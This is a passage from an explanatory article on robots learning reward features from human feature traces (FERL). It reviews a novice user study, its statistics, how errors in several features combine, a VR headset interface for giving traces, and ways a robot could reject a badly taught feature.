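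| Comparison of errors | Result |
|---|---|
| Untrained networks and experts | Untrained networks clearly worse (p < 0.0001) |
| Untrained networks and participants | Untrained networks clearly worse (p < 0.0001) |
| Participants and experts | No significant difference (p = 0.0964) |

The participants' errors were much closer to the experts' than to those of the untrained networks. This is good evidence that their traces taught the robot something, though an untrained network is easy to beat.

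The last row leaves open whether participants taught as well as experts, and Bobu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A p-value of 0.0964 means that if the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 10 per cent of such experiments. That is too often to rule out chance by the usual standard of 5 per cent, but it is hardly evidence that the groups are equal. The test also corrects for comparing three pairs of groups. Without that correction, the p-value would have been about 0.04.

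The reported p-value corresponds to a gap of about 2.1 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical amount by which chance shifts the result. The 95 per cent interval runs from slightly below zero to about 4.5 standard errors, so participants may have been marginally better than the experts, or the true gap may be twice the observed one. To show that the groups were practically equal, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a gap would be harmless, and then find that the whole interval lay below it.

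Two details of the design add to the uncertainty. The test treats the participants' 36 features as independent, but each person taught three of them, and someone who handles the mouse badly will probably do so each time. The article also describes the expert sets as ones that led to errors similar to those from the physical arm. If the researchers selected the sets for this similarity, the comparison penalized only the participants for any errors caused by using a mouse.

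### What the participants thought of it

After teaching, participants answered eight questions on a seven-point scale. They then saw maps of their traces and the learned features, and answered the same questions again along with three new ones. On the whole, they found it easy to think of traces, believed they understood how the traces affected the feature, and thought they had taught it successfully. There was weaker evidence that the procedure took little time or effort and caused little stress. Bobu and colleagues caution that study participants may lean towards positive answers.

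Most complaints were about the interface. Several participants knew which traces they wanted to give but found them frustrating to produce with a mouse. One wrote, "With manual control of the arm it would have been a lot easier." The arm moves in three dimensions but a mouse moves in only two, and it is hard to judge on a flat screen whether the hand is above the laptop or behind it.

Before seeing the results, participants who did better than average on all three features were more certain that the robot had learned the right feature (p = 0.001). They also felt more successful (p = 0.0203) and found teaching easier (p = 0.0202), but these two differences would not remain significant after correcting for testing at least eight questions. If the first result holds up, a robot could ask its teachers how sure they are that the teaching worked and use their answers to help judge whether it did.

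### From novice features to rewards

Bobu and colleagues next built rewards from the participants' features and compared them with the baseline from their earlier tests, a deep network trained on demonstrations.

| | One feature missing | All features taught |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the traces | Participants, in simulation | Participants, in simulation |
| Source of the weights | Experts' corrections | Experts' demonstrations |
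| Baseline's training data | Experts' demonstrations on the real arm | Experts' demonstrations on the real arm |
| Reward error | Lower with FERL (F(1, 62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001) | No significant difference |

With one feature missing, the result is fairly strong, as the choice of method accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in reward error left after allowing for the task. However, reward error was the only measure used here. In the tests with expert traces, FERL's lead was much smaller for planned trajectories than for reward error, so it is unclear how much difference a user would notice.

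When participants had taught every feature, the advantage disappeared. As with the comparison between participants and experts, the data didn't show a clear difference between the two methods, which doesn't mean they were equally good. Bobu and colleagues suspect that this was largely because of the simulator and expect better results from a physical arm, but they have not tested this.

No participant taught a whole reward in either case. The experts' input determined whether the robot should avoid the laptop and how strongly. The baseline had an even greater advantage, since all its data came from experts on the real arm. Judging the method for household use would require comparing novices' traces and corrections with novices' demonstrations, which this study doesn't do.

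### How errors in several features add up

Part of the difference between the two results follows from how a linear reward works. If each learned feature is off by an error eᵢ(s) in state s, the reward is off by the weighted sum of these errors. For two features with the same weight θ, the mean squared error of the reward is

$$\theta^2\, \overline{e_1^2} + \theta^2\, \overline{e_2^2} + 2\theta^2\, \overline{e_1 e_2}$$

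The bars stand for averages over all states. Suppose every taught feature has a mean squared error of m, while any feature an engineer wrote is exact.

| Features in the reward | Mean squared error of the reward |
|---|---|
| One exact, one taught | θ²m |
| Two taught, with unrelated errors that average zero | 2θ²m |
| Two taught, with the same error in every state | 4θ²m |

Replacing the exact feature with a taught one doubles the error if the mistakes are unrelated and quadruples it if they coincide. Mistakes in opposite directions could also cancel. But they may coincide here, because the same person taught all the features with the same mouse, and someone who misjudges depth on the screen may misplace the hand in a similar way each time.

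Errors in one feature can also distort the weight of another. For example, a participant might end the laptop traces at 20 centimetres instead of 30, so that the learned feature is already zero at 20. An expert then demonstrates a path 30 centimetres from the laptop, and the arm has to rise slightly to follow it. According to the learned feature, moving from 20 to 30 centimetres away has no benefit, so the robot can account for the extra height only by lowering the weight on the table feature.

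The online version is less exposed to this problem because it updates only the weight of the feature that a correction changed most. In the offline version, the robot fits all the weights together, using features that may all be wrong.

### Giving traces in a headset

A headset could remove the main complaint about the mouse, because the person can see the arm in depth and walk around it. RADER (Robot Action Demonstration in Extended Reality), which Ngui and colleagues built in 2024, shows a virtual UR5e arm through a Meta Quest 3 headset. The person can grab one segment, with a controller or a bare hand, and rotate it to change the angle of a single joint. They can also drag a sphere at the tip of the arm, and the software continuously computes joint angles that bring the robot's hand as close to the sphere as possible.

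The first way matters for features that concern the rest of the arm, such as keeping the elbow away from a vase. The physical UR5e has a force sensor only at its tip, so in the comparison tests a person could steer the hand but not the individual joints.

RADER runs FERL's original code with small changes. When the robot's confidence in its features is too low, the headset displays a request for a feature trace. The person starts and stops the recording from a menu, and the system stores the arm's joint angles at short intervals. FERL also needs the torque on each joint to evaluate corrections. A virtual arm cannot measure a push, so the software estimates each torque from the joint's angular acceleration and the real joint's moment of inertia.

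A virtual arm also lets people safely start a trace in the state the robot should learn to avoid. With a real arm, a slip in that state could damage the laptop or hurt the person, especially if the robot is holding a knife or something heavy. Ngui and colleagues add that real arms can have stiff joints, which may exclude people with physical impairments from teaching by hand.

To test the system, they taught three features with both the virtual arm and a physical UR5e, using ten random draws of ten traces from a pool of 20. They plot the average errors but don't give the numerical values.

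| Feature | Error with the virtual arm |
|---|---|
| Table | Comparable to the physical arm |
| Laptop | Lower on average than with the physical arm |
| Distance from a person | Very similar to the physical arm |

The better result for the laptop is probably weak evidence about headsets in general. Ngui and colleagues attribute it to the translucent guide column above the virtual laptop. The physical arm had no such guide, although a vertical rod or light beam might have served the same purpose.

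The more important limitation is that Ngui and colleagues gave all the traces themselves. Their experiment shows that people who know the method can teach these features about as well with a virtual arm as with a real one. It doesn't show that novices can, or that novices would do better with a headset than with a mouse. The group planned a study with people who are not robotics experts, but in their later work on traces that move objects, they again gave all the traces themselves and listed a user study as future work. They are also extending the system to two-arm tasks, according to Parasol Lab's project page, *Immersive HRI*.

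The tests of FERL in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* don't fill this gap either, because simulated teachers gave the feature traces.

### Can the robot turn down a bad feature?

A novice will sometimes teach a feature badly, and FERL adds it to the reward anyway. Bobu and colleagues suggest two checks, repeating the confidence test and asking the person, which might catch some of these mistakes.

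The robot could repeat the confidence test without anything more from the person, by checking whether the longer list of features explains the push that made it ask for traces. In the earlier example with two directions, a push of 4 units sideways and 3 down had a confidence of about 0.06, because height explained only the downward part. A laptop feature changes when the arm moves sideways, so once it is on the list, no gentler push has the same effect on the features, and the confidence becomes unlimited. If the new feature didn't change with sideways movement, the confidence would stay at about 0.06 and the robot could discard the feature.

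But a feature can respond to a push and still have the wrong values. In this example, even an untrained network would probably pass the test, since its output changes at least a little with sideways movement. The test is stricter on an arm with seven joints. If the robot already has two features, five independent directions remain unexplained, and a feature that responds to an arbitrary one of them would account for about a fifth of the unexplained effort on average. That would raise a confidence of 0.06 to only about 0.08, still below FERL's threshold of 0.1.

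More plausible mistakes would be harder to catch. A feature that follows the wrist instead of the hand would explain most of the push, because the two move together. The test also covers only the place where the push happened, so the feature could be wrong on the other side of the laptop. The robot could ask for one extra trace from a new direction and check that the feature's value falls along it. This would take the person little effort and test more of the workspace.

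The alternative is to show the person a map of the feature, or the behaviour that results from it, and ask for approval. Participants in the 12-person study saw maps of their features but could not reject any. Their reactions suggest that many would have approved them. They tended to believe that the robot had learned the right feature, and seeing the maps made them more confident that they had taught it well. Yet the same features gave no reliable advantage when the robot combined them into a reward, because a map can look roughly right even when the feature is too inaccurate to improve the reward.

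People may be better at comparing features than at approving one. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) taught a robot how the situation changes the importance of a feature it already has. For example, distance from a person may matter more when the robot is carrying something sharp. Their twelve participants compared pairs of states instead of giving traces. For each pair, they chose the state that better respected the feature or said that the two were equal. The robot learned one feature from the first 25 answers, one from the first 50 and one from all 100. Participants then inspected these three features and the original on a screen, without knowing which was which.

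They rated all three trained features above the original, and the feature trained on 50 answers above the one trained on 25 (p < 0.05 in each case). Ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers. So people can recognise a better feature when they have others to compare it with. A robot that learned from traces could train several networks on the same traces, show them all to the person, and let them choose one or reject the whole set.

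Showing people the robot's behaviour instead of a map looks less promising. In the study by Merker and colleagues, demonstrations that people gave after watching the robot's current path led to rewards no better than those given without guidance (p = 0.966), even though the experimenters had told everyone all four objectives. This evidence is indirect, because the experimenters did not ask anyone to accept or reject a feature, but it suggests that people may not work out from one movement which feature is at fault. A single path also shows a feature's values only along that path.

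Neither of the two proposed checks seems to have had a test with features learned from traces.

### Teaching someone else's concern

Participants taught features that somebody else had defined. The experimenters told them which features to teach and made sure everyone understood them the same way. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test whether people can teach features they know only implicitly, as they would have to after stepping in to correct a robot.

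The laptop's owner has to work out several things that the participants didn't. She has to realise that the cup's closeness to the laptop bothers her, rather than the speed of the arm or the tilt of the cup. Then she has to decide where the problem is worst and how far away the cup has to be before she stops minding. A mistake in any of these would spoil the feature, however steadily she moved the arm.

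People also differ on the missing decisions. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let twelve participants teach their own preferences about how sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person. Six wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five different variations. The experimenters had still chosen the feature and what it should depend on, so this study also left out the step of identifying the problem.

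When people teach a feature for a concern of their own, there is no formula to measure its error against. The blind comparison from that study would not need one. Participants could interrupt a robot when it does something they dislike, give traces for that concern, and then rank the learned feature against others without knowing which one was theirs.
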